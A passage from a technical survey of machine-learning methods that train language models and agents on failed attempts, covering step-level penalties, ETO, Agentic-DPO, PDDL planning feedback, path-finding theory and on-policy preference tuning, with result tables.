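3. Have Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a reward model for mathematical steps judge each step. A step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong, while one that corrects the error or starts a new approach can count as sound.
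4. Treat a step as sound only if both judges accept it.
5. Train on the stored solutions, multiplying the penalty on sound steps by a constant, usually 0.5.

If 24 of the 32 solutions are correct, each failure has an advantage of −0.75. Its faulty steps keep that weight, and its sound steps have it multiplied by a constant, here 0.5, which gives −0.375. A constant of zero would remove the penalty on sound steps, and a negative constant would reward them.

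Yang and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average accuracy on two years of AIME, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| RFT | 64.6% |
| DPO | 65.8% |
| GRPO on stored solutions | 66.6% |
| TOPR | 67.1% |
| Their method with an equal penalty on all steps | 67.4% |
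| Their method with a softer penalty on sound steps | 68.5% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the steps were judged, and judging them added about one point. RFT, which ignored the failures, made the model worse. Yang and colleagues suspect that training the model on its own solutions overwrote better ones it had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

The judges disagreed widely about which steps were sound. Claude accepted steps containing 65 million tokens, the reward model accepted 38 million, and both accepted only 26 million. Average accuracy on the two AIME tests was almost the same with each set of labels, at 62.8%, 63.1% and 63.3%, compared with 61.3% when every step was penalized equally. Some of the gain might therefore come from softening the penalty in general, rather than from identifying sound steps. A run that softened the penalty on randomly chosen steps would test this.

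### Useful actions in an expert's failures

An agent often learns by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, which tend to be on easier tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop with over a million products, GPT-4 completed about 35% of the training tasks. After several rounds of RFT, a smaller model still couldn't solve about half of the tasks GPT-4 had failed. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* that GPT-4's failed attempts often included actions the smaller model rarely used, such as opening the next page of results or going back to search again.

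To find the useful actions, they start the smaller model partway through a failed expert attempt and let it finish the task. For example, if the smaller model fails from the start but succeeds from the point GPT-4 reached after two actions, those two actions and the smaller model's successful ending form a complete solution that ordinary SFT can use.

The restarts also expose bad actions. If the smaller model succeeds from one point but fails from a later one, the expert probably did something in between that made the task harder. Lan and colleagues then look for a successful recovery from the later point and train only on the actions after that point, so the model learns to recover without imitating the mistake.

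Researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 11,338 expert attempts at WebShop tasks, 4,106 of which succeeded. They also tested the method on ScienceWorld, a text game with simple experiments.

| Training | WebShop success | ScienceWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on successful expert attempts | 46.4% | 61.0% |
| SFT on all expert attempts | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| SFT with failed expert attempts labelled as bad | 37.2% | 54.0% |
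| RFT with one attempt per task per round | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| RFT with six attempts per task per round | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| Restarts from expert attempts, with six attempts per task per round | 58.4% | 68.5% |

Restarts beat RFT by 4.8 and 6.0 points with the same number of attempts. Adding GPT-3.5's attempts raised WebShop success to 62.0%, but this version used 11 attempts per task. On a smaller version of the dataset, one round of restarts reached 40% success with two attempts per task, while RFT did not reach 40% even with 11.

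Selecting the useful actions worked much better than imitating or labelling whole failures, even though both approaches used GPT-4's attempts. This shows that a failed attempt can contain good examples. But the selection method has no negative gradient, so its results don't show whether lowering the probability of the bad examples helps.

A single restart from each point is also a noisy test. If the smaller model succeeds 30% of the time from either point, it will fail from the first and succeed from the second 21% of the time, making the expert's actions look helpful when they made no difference.

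### When every attempt fails

GRPO provides no learning signal from a task when every attempt at it fails. A related method, GiGPO, also compares what happened after several attempts reached the same situation, but it has the same problem if all of those continuations fail. *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (Zhou and Li, 2026) found that early in training on WebShop, over 90% of steps under GRPO and about 65% under GiGPO had zero advantage.

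Some of these failures still get closer to the goal than others. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, one task is to put a cooled mug on the countertop. One failed attempt picks up the mug and approaches the fridge, while another picks up the wrong object. Zhou and Li give each situation a potential $\Phi$, an estimate of how promising it is. It combines progress markers, such as holding the right object, with how often attempts that reached the situation succeeded, and subtracts a penalty for going in circles. When a comparison between continuations gives no signal, the advantage of a step is

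$$A = \gamma\,\Phi(\text{next situation}) - \Phi(\text{current situation}), \qquad \gamma = 0.95$$

Suppose the potential is 0.1 at the start, 0.4 when holding the mug and 0.5 at the fridge with it. Picking up the mug then has an advantage of +0.28, and walking to the fridge with it has +0.075. Putting the mug back down instead of walking to the fridge returns the potential to 0.1 and has an advantage of −0.305. Training can therefore reinforce the useful first steps of an attempt that failed.

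The weight on this signal starts at 1 and shrinks as the model succeeds more often. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs. GiGPO has two versions, only one of which divides by the spread of the returns.

| Model and test | GRPO | GiGPO with division | GiGPO without division | Zhou and Li's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.7% | 86.1% | 91.1% |
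| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 70.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 91.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 75.5% |

The method improved the small model by 4.4 and 5.3 points over the version of GiGPO it builds on. For the larger model, the gains were 1.1 and 2.7 points, and the method led the better version of GiGPO on WebShop by only 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs. The larger model gained less, possibly because it has fewer groups in which every attempt fails.

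The signal has to fade during training because a potential that correlates with progress can reward the model for reaching promising situations without finishing the task, and comparisons between real outcomes are more informative late in training. When Zhou and Li kept the signal at full strength throughout, the small model's success on WebShop fell to 60.4%, below plain GiGPO.

The progress markers also bring in outside knowledge. Training adjusts their weights, but the researchers wrote the rules that detect a picked-up object or an opened product page. GRPO and GiGPO did not use these rules, so the gain comes from the rules as well as from the failed attempts.

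### The cost of finding the faulty step

These methods save training data but usually need more computation or more information.

| Method | Extra sampling or judging | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Four continuations from each step of a failed solution | A program that can check answers |
| Setlur and colleagues | Five continuations from each step of eight failed solutions per problem | A program that can check answers, and a model that SFT has not overtrained |
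| *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* | Reinforcement learning for a separate model, with every sample scored | A reward model and a language model as judge |
| Yang and colleagues | 32 long solutions per problem, and two judgements on each step of 14,896 failures | A strong language model and a reward model for steps |
| Lan and colleagues | Five restarts from each expert attempt in every round | An environment that can resume from any point |
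| Zhou and Li | None | Hand-written progress markers |

For a five-step solution like the one about coats, Setlur and colleagues' method would need continuations from four unfinished points. Sampling five continuations from each point in eight failed solutions would require up to 160 per problem, on top of the 100 samples for RFT. Much longer reasoning has more points to test, and finishing from each one takes more computation. Setlur and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 1,000 hours on machines with eight H100 GPUs.

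Zhou and Li report an overhead of 0.16% to 0.20% for their method, but this includes only the calculation of advantages. A complete training step took 12% longer than with GiGPO on ALFWorld and 8% longer on WebShop, mostly because generating the attempts and updating the model were slower.

A reference solution can replace the repeated sampling used to estimate success rates at every step. In *InT* (2026), a model compares its failed reasoning with a human-written solution, identifies the step where it went wrong and proposes a replacement for that step. The model that failed can do this because comparing two solutions is easier than solving the problem. The method needs a written solution to each problem, whereas the sampling methods need only the final answer.

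## Results on planning and multi-step agent tasks

Planning is hard for models trained by imitation because one invalid action makes the whole plan fail. A model that picks a valid action 99% of the time writes a valid 10-action plan 90% of the time, but a valid 80-action plan only 45% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduces the average error per token, which can be very small even when most long plans contain a mistake.

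Most problems also have many valid plans. Suppose two trucks in different cities must each drive to a parcel, load it, drive on and unload it. Each truck's four actions have a fixed order, but the two sequences can interleave in any way, which gives 70 valid plans of eight actions. A dataset may contain only one of them, and SFT then makes the equally good alternatives less likely, as in the first section. Agent tasks, in which an environment responds after every action, have both features. A shopping agent can find the same product through several searches, but buying the wrong one ends the attempt.

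### Planners trained on solved problems

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 600 Blocksworld problems, each preceded by one worked example, and it solved 6 (1%). Fine-tuning on 1,000 solved problems raised this to about 20%. In their user study, 39 of 50 people (78%) wrote a valid plan.

SFT planners have since become much better at problems like those they trained on. In *Unlocking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning*, Li, Chen and Varakantham (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, which solved none of their Blocksworld problems before training. After training on 1,000 four-block examples, it solved 91.3% of new four-block problems. In a separate experiment, it solved 99% of new five-block problems after training on about 20,000 five-block examples, and training on 7,500 examples chosen for variety gave the same result.

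Performance drops when test problems differ from those used in training. The model that Li and colleagues trained on four-block problems solved only 46.4% of five-block problems and 15.0% of six-block ones. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) tested transfer to different domains. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 examples from ten planning domains wrote valid plans for 82.9% of problems in those domains and for none in two domains left out of training.

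### ETO and whole-trajectory pairs

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, trained agents on their own failures with a method called exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO).

1. Fine-tune a model on expert trajectories, applying the loss only to the agent's reasoning and actions.
2. Have the resulting agent attempt each training task once.
3. Pair each attempt with the expert's trajectory for the same task. The one with the higher final reward becomes the preferred response, and pairs with equal rewards are discarded.
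4. Train on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), using the agent from step 2 as the reference model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new agent.

The experiments used WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, the three environments from the previous section. Expert trajectories averaged 4.9 turns in WebShop, 14.4 in ScienceWorld and 10.1 in ALFWorld. ScienceWorld and ALFWorld also have test tasks that differ from the training tasks in an important way, such as boiling lead when the training task was to boil water.

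The table gives average rewards out of 100 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. In ALFWorld the reward is all or nothing, so its figures are success rates. "Best of ten" means the SFT agent made ten attempts and only the one with the highest reward counted.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, unseen tasks | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
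| None | 17.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT, best of ten | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO's largest gain over SFT was 12 points on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, where RFT gained 1.3. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B improved by 11.0 and 10.3 points on the same test, so this result does not depend on one model. The 5.2-point gain on unseen ALFWorld tasks is less certain because it amounts to 7 of 134 tasks.

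ETO and RFT start from the same agent and use the same expert trajectories and training tasks. RFT adds the agent's successes to the expert data, while ETO uses the attempts that scored differently from the expert's. But the two methods also use different losses, and in two of the three environments ETO collected new attempts for a second round. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for ETO's whole procedure than for the benefit of training on failures alone.

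PPO's results here understate what reinforcement learning can achieve. Song and colleagues attribute its collapse on ALFWorld to unstable training and the all-or-nothing reward. Newer methods perform much better with that reward. In the experiments by Zhou and Li described earlier, GRPO reached 72.8% on ALFWorld with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters.

### Where ETO stops working

Scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for the first two rounds of ETO and then declined. On ALFWorld, the first round helped, but the second and third left the agent performing worse than with SFT alone. Song and colleagues suggest that the agent overfits because every round uses the same tasks and expert trajectories.

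Another experiment used pairs of single actions instead of whole trajectories. The agent followed the expert's trajectory up to some point and then chose the next action itself, and the final reward determined whether that action counted as good or bad. The settings that had given 67.4 on WebShop with whole-trajectory pairs gave only 8.3 with single-action pairs. A learning rate ten times smaller and a $\beta$ of 0.5 instead of 0.1 raised the score to 62.8, still slightly below SFT. Mixing both kinds of pair gave 64.3. The final reward may be too noisy a measure of one action, since a good action can precede a later mistake. Whole-trajectory pairs, however, penalise sound early actions along with the mistake (see the previous section).

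Another experiment used no expert trajectories. The untrained Llama model explored WebShop, and each pair consisted of a better and a worse attempt at the same task.

| Training without expert trajectories | WebShop reward |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| ETO | 12.5 |
| RFT | 48.4 |
| RFT, then ETO | 51.2 |

ETO alone made the untrained agent worse, while RFT nearly tripled its score. ETO helped only after RFT, when it added 2.8 points. This fits the earlier softmax analysis, in which the model's existing distribution determines where the probability taken from a failure goes. An agent that rarely does anything useful has few good actions to receive that probability. The preferred attempts were also the agent's own, so many were probably poor.

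### Agentic-DPO and the student's next mistake

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, made single-action comparisons work by changing how they choose the rejected action. For each situation in an expert trajectory, the student (the model being trained) proposes four possible next actions. The method discards any that it cannot parse or that are equivalent to the expert's action. The remaining action with the highest probability under the student becomes the rejected one, and the expert's action is the preferred one. If no actions remain, training skips that situation for the round.

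The method needs no environment or reward because no one carries out the rejected action. But it can treat a valid action as wrong just because it differs from the expert's. In the two-truck example, starting with the second truck would count as a mistake if the expert started with the first.

DPO here uses a strength that depends on the length of the actions:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\max(|a^+|,\,|a^-|)}}$$

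where $|a^+|$ and $|a^-|$ are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected actions. An SFT term on the expert's action, with weight $\lambda$, accompanies the preference loss. Chen and Yuille also show the model each decision in several formats, for example by renaming the tools, so that it learns which action to choose and not merely how to write it.

The researchers tested the method on three benchmarks. StableToolBench tests calls to software tools, the retail part of τ-bench tests customer service in conversations with a simulated user, and Mind2Web tests whether the model chooses the right action on recorded web pages. The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over three runs.

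| Training | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 16.5% | 35.2% |
| SFT | 78.5% | 21.7% | 45.6% |
| SFT with varied formats | 92.2% | 23.8% | 52.4% |
| DFT, a reweighted form of SFT | 93.0% | 33.0% | 55.6% |
| ETO | 92.5% | 20.9% | 56.8% |
| GRPO | 88.6% | 40.0% | not run |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1% | 41.4% | 64.4% |

The row for SFT with varied formats shows how much the extra formats contributed. On StableToolBench, they account for 13.7 of the 15.6 points by which Agentic-DPO beat SFT. On τ-bench, they account for only 2.1 of 19.7 points, so most of that gain came from the preference stage. But DFT, which uses only the expert's actions, beat SFT by 11.3 points on τ-bench, so better use of positive examples can close more than half of the gap between SFT and Agentic-DPO.

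ETO's score on τ-bench varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across the three runs. GRPO matched Agentic-DPO on τ-bench within the margin of error. However, each GRPO training step took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 1.6 times for Agentic-DPO. On StableToolBench, GRPO often got no training signal because all four attempts in a group were right or all four were wrong.

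### How much the preference loss contributes

The negative examples in Agentic-DPO may have little effect early in preference training. Chen and Yuille show that at the start, the SFT term and the preference loss push the action scores in the same direction on average, with weights of $\lambda$ and $\beta/2$. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 0.008, so by this formula the preference loss supplies less than 1% of the initial push, and length scaling reduces its share further. That share can grow later, since the SFT push shrinks as the model learns the expert's action.

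With such a small $\beta$, the push on the rejected action also hardly fades, so the SFT term has to limit the damage. For an action of 64 tokens, $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.001, and the gap between the two changes in log-probability would have to reach about 2,900 before the push fell to a tenth of its starting strength. At the $\beta$ of 0.1 used in an earlier example, a gap of 29 was enough.

Experiments with Qwen3.5-2B on StableToolBench bear this out.

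| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1% |
| SFT with varied formats | 83.4% |
| Agentic-DPO without the SFT term during preference training | 72.5% |
| Agentic-DPO without varied formats | 88.0% |
| Agentic-DPO without initial SFT | 0.0% |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9% |

Preference training with the SFT term left the model 7.5 points above SFT with varied formats, but removing the term left it 10.9 points below that baseline. None of these runs continued SFT on the same selected situations without the preference loss, so the results don't separate the benefit of penalising the student's mistakes from the benefit of more practice at the points where the student can still go wrong.

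The choice of situations may well matter. The method concentrates on decisions where the student still proposes a different action from the expert's, and using a quarter of the expert data, it performed about as well as SFT with varied formats on all of it. Sampling more than two to four candidate actions per situation helped little further, so one plausible mistake per situation seems to be enough.

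The student's mistakes also appear only in situations that an expert reached, so Agentic-DPO gives the student no practice at recovering from a wrong turn early in a conversation. Chen and Yuille acknowledge this limit and expect online reinforcement learning to do better on tasks that require exploration far beyond the expert data.

### Failures that a plan checker can explain

Formal planning problems allow more precise feedback. Researchers usually write them in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file gives the objects, starting state and goal. A checker such as VAL can then report which precondition an action violated.

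*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) used this feedback in a method called PDDL-Instruct. The model was first trained on correct plans and deliberately broken ones, each with an explanation of why it worked or failed. It then wrote its own plans, describing the state after each action, and was trained further on VAL's feedback for up to 15 rounds. It received no feedback from VAL during the final test.

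| Training of Llama-3-8B | Blocksworld | Blocksworld with disguised names | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| Explained plans only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| VAL feedback only | 72% | 17% | 45% |
| Both, with VAL reporting only valid or invalid | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both, with VAL giving the reason | 94% | 64% | 79% |

The last two rows differ only in the detail of the feedback, and more detail raised scores by 5 to 15 points. For planning, then, feedback on why an action failed is more useful than feedback only on whether it failed. The value of the broken plans themselves is unclear, since no model was trained on the correct plans alone. The results also don't show the effect of lowering the broken plans' probability, because the plans were used as material to explain, much like the labelled failures in an earlier section.

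A later reproduction of PDDL-Instruct had less favourable results. In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 24,000 examples from eight domains and tested it on 480 new problems. PDDL-Instruct solved 54.4% of them, while ordinary SFT on plans solved 76.3%. PDDL-Instruct did much better than SFT on Blocksworld (86.7% against 33.3%) but much worse on Miconic, an elevator-scheduling domain (13.3% against 81.7%). It also did worse on plans of more than about 80 actions, solving 21.3% against 56.9% for SFT, possibly because describing every intermediate position of a long plan gives the model more chances to make an error.

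### Preference pairs from broken problem files

A language model can also translate a task description into a PDDL problem file and leave the search for a plan to a conventional planner. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, trained models for this task with SFT followed by DPO. They made the rejected files by automatically altering correct ones, then used a planner to keep only those that were unsolvable or led to much worse plans. For example, a parcel-delivery file that omits the connection between two places can look normal, but no truck can make the journey.

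The planner makes these labels more reliable than labels based on appearance. However, the altered files are not the model's own mistakes. If the model would almost never write them, penalising them teaches it little and risks the squeezing effect.

Their results do not show whether DPO helped, because no row compares SFT with SFT followed by DPO. The planner success rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 9.7% before training to 80.1% in the SFT row, then to 80.7% when the model used the planner's error messages to repair its file at test time. SFT does not always help on this task. It lowered the success rate of GPT-OSS-20B from 37.5% to 29.7%, and repair at test time brought it back to 37.6%.

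### Planning with GRPO

Liu and colleagues provide a clearer test of reinforcement learning in their own system. They first trained a model with SFT to reason backwards from the goal, noting which action makes each required condition true. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct formatting, consistent reasoning, and either a valid plan or partial progress towards the goal.

They also trained a second model to repair faulty plans. They made its training data by taking valid plans and removing an action, changing the order or inserting an action that undid a needed condition. The repair model receives the broken plan and a diagnosis as input, and its training target is always a good edit.

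Switching GRPO and repair on and off separately gives a direct measure of each. The averages over seven domains below exclude Blocksworld.

| Training | Blocksworld | Other seven domains | All eight domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on plans alone | 33.3% | 82.4% | 76.3% |
| SFT with backward reasoning | 43.3% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| The same, plus GRPO | 75.0% | 82.6% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus repair | 55.0% | 91.4% | 86.9% |
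| The same, plus GRPO and repair | 83.3% | 91.9% | 90.8% |

GRPO added 2.7 points without repair and 4.0 points with it, and nearly all of the gain came from Blocksworld. In the other seven domains, the average fell by 1.4 points without repair and rose by 0.5 with it. Most of those domains already had high scores, but Logistics and Miconic had plenty of room to improve, and their scores fell with GRPO without repair.

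Repair added 7.9 points without GRPO and 9.2 with it. Its advantage over training alone is that VAL checks each plan at test time and the model gets up to three chances to fix it. For planning problems with a reliable checker, repairing a failed plan may be more useful than penalising it. The full system's advantage over ordinary SFT was largest on the longest plans, where it solved 82.5% of problems and SFT solved 56.9%.

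These comparisons hold the base model, the training problems and the initial SFT constant, but they don't isolate the effect of GRPO's negative updates. That would require a version that rewarded good plans and ignored bad ones. For comparison, Kimi-K2.5, a much larger general-purpose model that the researchers did not train on these problems, solved 89.4% of them.

### A theory of SFT on path-finding

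Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied these methods in a simplified setting where they could prove what each method learns. They treated planning as finding a path through a graph. In Blocksworld, each node is an arrangement of the blocks, and an edge joins two arrangements if a single move turns one into the other. The model receives a start node and a target node, then writes the path one node at a time.

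Their main assumption is that the model's scores for the next node depend only on the target and the current node. The attention patterns of their small trained models roughly support this. Under the assumption, SFT has a simple solution. Let $N_{t,c,k}$ be the number of times that node $k$ follows node $c$ in training paths with target $t$. The best SFT policy is

$$\pi(k \mid t, c) = \frac{N_{t,c,k}}{\sum_{k'} N_{t,c,k'}}$$

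Take the three-block problem from the first section, with all the blocks on the table and a target of A on B on C. Suppose ten training paths pass through this arrangement. Eight of them put B on C next, and two put A on B, which is a detour. If $q$ is the probability of putting B on C, the SFT loss is

$$-8\log q - 2\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.8$. The model therefore takes the detour 20% of the time, because that is how often the data contain it. A third legal move that never appears in the data gets a probability of zero. If no training path with this target passes through the arrangement, the loss places no constraint on what the model does there.

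SFT also doesn't combine facts from separate paths. Suppose some paths show how to get from arrangement A to B, and others from B to C, but no path with C as its target passes through A. Together the paths contain a route from A to C, but nothing in the formula would lead the model to follow it. This could help explain why the SFT planners above do so well on familiar problems and so poorly when the target or problem size changes, though real language models can generalise in far more ways than this theory allows.

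### Exploration and the loss of alternatives

A policy gradient, the update behind REINFORCE and GRPO, can amount to SFT on the model's own correct paths, as shown earlier for REINFORCE. This happens when valid paths get a reward of 1, all others get 0 and there is no KL penalty. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy gradient outperforms SFT mainly because exploration finds paths missing from the original dataset. Invalid moves lose probability only because valid ones gain it, so in this setting the model learns to plan without a direct penalty for failures.

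The same result explains why alternatives disappear. Suppose both moves in the example always lead to a valid path and have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Each score's average change is then zero, because the more likely move is rewarded more often but its score rises less each time. Individual updates still change the probabilities. With a step size of 1, sampling the likely move raises its probability to 0.86, and sampling the other move lowers the likely move's probability to 0.45.

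These random changes make the distribution less even on average. Its KL divergence from an even split is 0.22 before the update and either 0.35 (first case) or 0.01 (second case) afterwards, with an expected value of 0.28. Wang and colleagues prove that this expected divergence never falls once invalid moves have disappeared. In their experiments, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and eventually wrote only one path for each pair of nodes. Its accuracy on new pairs then declined.

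A KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ limits this loss. At convergence, the probability of each surviving move is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(k)\, e^{p_k/\lambda}$, where $p_k$ is the chance that the move leads to a valid path. This has the same form as the RLHF solution given earlier. If both moves always succeed, their probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2. But the penalty can also keep invalid moves likely. Suppose the reference model gives the only valid move a probability of 1% and an invalid move 99%. Training raises the valid move's probability to only 7% with $\lambda = 0.5$, but to 99.6% with $\lambda = 0.1$.

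### Why Q-learning needs a penalty for invalid moves

Penalties for mistakes are essential for Q-learning, another kind of reinforcement learning. Here the model's score for a move is an estimate of the total reward that will follow it. Write $f(t,c)[k]$ for the score of moving from node $c$ to node $k$ with target $t$. Training reduces the squared error

$$\Big(f(t,c)[k] - R - \max_{k'} f(t,k)[k']\Big)^2$$

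where $R$ is the immediate reward and the last term is the best score available from the next node.

If the reward $R$ is 1 when the model completes a valid path and 0 at every other step, the score of an intermediate move must equal the best score from the node it leads to. That score doesn't depend on the current node, so it can't distinguish legal moves from illegal ones. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a given target, all moves to intermediate nodes get the same score. In their experiments, training with this reward gave almost zero accuracy on both training and test pairs.

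They fixed the problem by giving a reward of 1 for reaching the target and subtracting 1 for every illegal move. The scores then settle at these values:

| | Legal move | Illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| The target is reachable from the next node | 1 | 0 |
| The target is not reachable from the next node | 0 | −1 |

The model learns which moves are legal from the penalty. The scores settle at values that reflect this only if training keeps trying every move from every node, including the illegal ones, so the data must include failures, which would be harmful in SFT. All good moves end up with the same score, so the model retains alternative moves. But detours score as well as direct moves because the reward doesn't favour shorter plans.

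Q-learning with this reward had about the same training accuracy as the policy gradient and better accuracy on new pairs. It also worked about as well with paths from the original SFT model as with fresh ones. Stale failures cause more trouble in GRPO because it lowers a move's probability each time the move appears, while Q-learning estimates the move's value. But when most of the training pairs were new to the model, Q-learning improved more slowly than before.

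### From small graphs to Blocksworld

The evidence for the theory comes from very small models. Most experiments used a transformer with one layer and one attention head on a random graph of 100 nodes, with about 20% of the reachable pairs in the training set. Every node was a single token, so the model never had to read a description or work out the effects of an action.

For Blocksworld, Wang and colleagues built a graph of the 73 possible arrangements of four blocks, trained on 50,000 paths, and then measured how strongly the model's weights represented each legal move. SFT learned the rarer moves poorly, although every one appeared in the data. Policy gradient did better, and Q-learning recovered nearly all of them. The test shows whether the weights represent the legal moves, but it doesn't measure how many problems the model solves, and all pairs of arrangements were in the training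 data.

The theory also implies that exploration has a limited benefit for transfer, because a model that explores one graph learns only that graph's moves. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* found the same limit in a larger model. Further training with the result of VAL's check as the reward matched SFT on familiar domains in half as many passes over the data, but did not improve results on unfamiliar ones.

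## Whether the gains come from negative examples or from fresh sampling

Many of the methods that beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in the previous sections train both on negative examples and on outputs that the model has just produced. Fresh outputs can help without negative examples, as they do in rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), and in the path-finding theory they explain most of the policy gradient's advantage over SFT. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to vary one factor and hold the other fixed.

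### Three properties of a training method

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by whether they use on-policy sampling, whether they make several updates on each sample, and whether they have a negative gradient.

| Method | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
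| REINFORCE | Yes | No | Yes |
| DPO and IPO | No | Does not apply | Yes |
| SFT on preferred responses | No | Does not apply | No |
| Repeated RFT and reward-weighted regression | Yes | Yes | No |

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) is SFT on the model's own samples, with each sample weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Every weight is positive, so RWR pushes the probability of a poor sample up weakly instead of pushing it down.

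In the language-model experiments, the reward model that scores the fresh samples was trained on the same preference pairs that the offline methods use directly. On-policy sampling therefore adds no new human judgements, so any benefit has to come from applying the existing ones to the language model's current responses.

### When each property helps

In the simplest test, an artificial task, a tiny transformer wrote ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and received the average of the ten tokens' rewards. In the hard version, the reward peaked at token 70, which the starting policy seldom produced. In the easy version, it peaked at token 20, close to the tokens the starting policy produced most often.

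With a fixed dataset, IPO learned a better policy than either RWR or SFT on the best of ten responses. Penalizing the other nine responses closed most of the gap between best-of-ten SFT and IPO. The penalty applied only to responses above a probability threshold, which kept the loss bounded. In the easy version, RWR came closer to IPO, and best-of-ten SFT beat IPO when responses were shortened to a single token.

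They then trained language models on invented preferences about response length. In one task, shorter was always better. In another, the best length was 203, the average in the dataset, so the starting model already wrote good responses. A third task also rewarded brevity, but they artificially shortened 95% of the responses in the preference data, making them unlike the model's own.

The table gives results for the hard version of the token task and the two brevity tasks, where the ideal length is zero.

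| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Token task, reward | Brevity, length | Brevity with shortened data, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO or DPO | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy IPO or DPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Neither fresh sampling nor a negative gradient is consistently more valuable. Fresh samples without a negative gradient beat a negative gradient on fixed data in the token task, but did far worse in the first brevity task. The difference between them in the last column is well within the variation between runs. Combining the two did best or tied for best throughout. However, PPO also combines them and trailed on-policy DPO on brevity, so the choice of loss matters too. When the target was the average length, all the methods did about equally well.

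Reusing samples was less harmful than using stale ones. PPO learned as well with eight updates per batch as with one, probably because clipping removes samples that no longer fit the current model. Best-of-N training, which has no clipping, improved with two updates per batch instead of one but got worse with many more.

Tajwar and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on general instructions, using a reward model in place of human judges. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, both RWR and REINFORCE did worse as their samples became more stale. DPO improved the starting model more than SFT on preferred responses did, both for Pythia and for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on answers from stronger models. SFT can be enough when good responses are already likely, but negative examples and fresh sampling matter more when the model has to change a lot.

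### Why SFT on preferred responses moves slowly

A short calculation shows how limited one round of SFT on preferred responses is. Suppose that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and let $w(y)$ be the average chance that response $y$ wins. The preferred response is then $y$ with probability

$$2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,w(y)$$

which can never exceed twice the original probability. If the reference model writes the best answer 1% of the time, a model that fits the preferred responses perfectly writes it 2% of the time. DPO's best policy, derived earlier, has no such ceiling. Fresh sampling is another way past the ceiling. If the model samples new pairs after each round, the best answer's probability nearly doubles every time at first and reaches 72% after seven rounds.

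Tajwar and colleagues describe the contrast in terms of two KL divergences between the current model $p$ and the best policy $q$. Offline supervised methods minimise the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is large if the model neglects anything that $q$ often writes. Such objectives are called mode-covering. On-policy reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is large if the model often writes something that $q$ avoids. Such objectives are mode-seeking, since the model can reduce the divergence by settling on some of the good responses. For a single softmax, one step changes the score of response $y$ by

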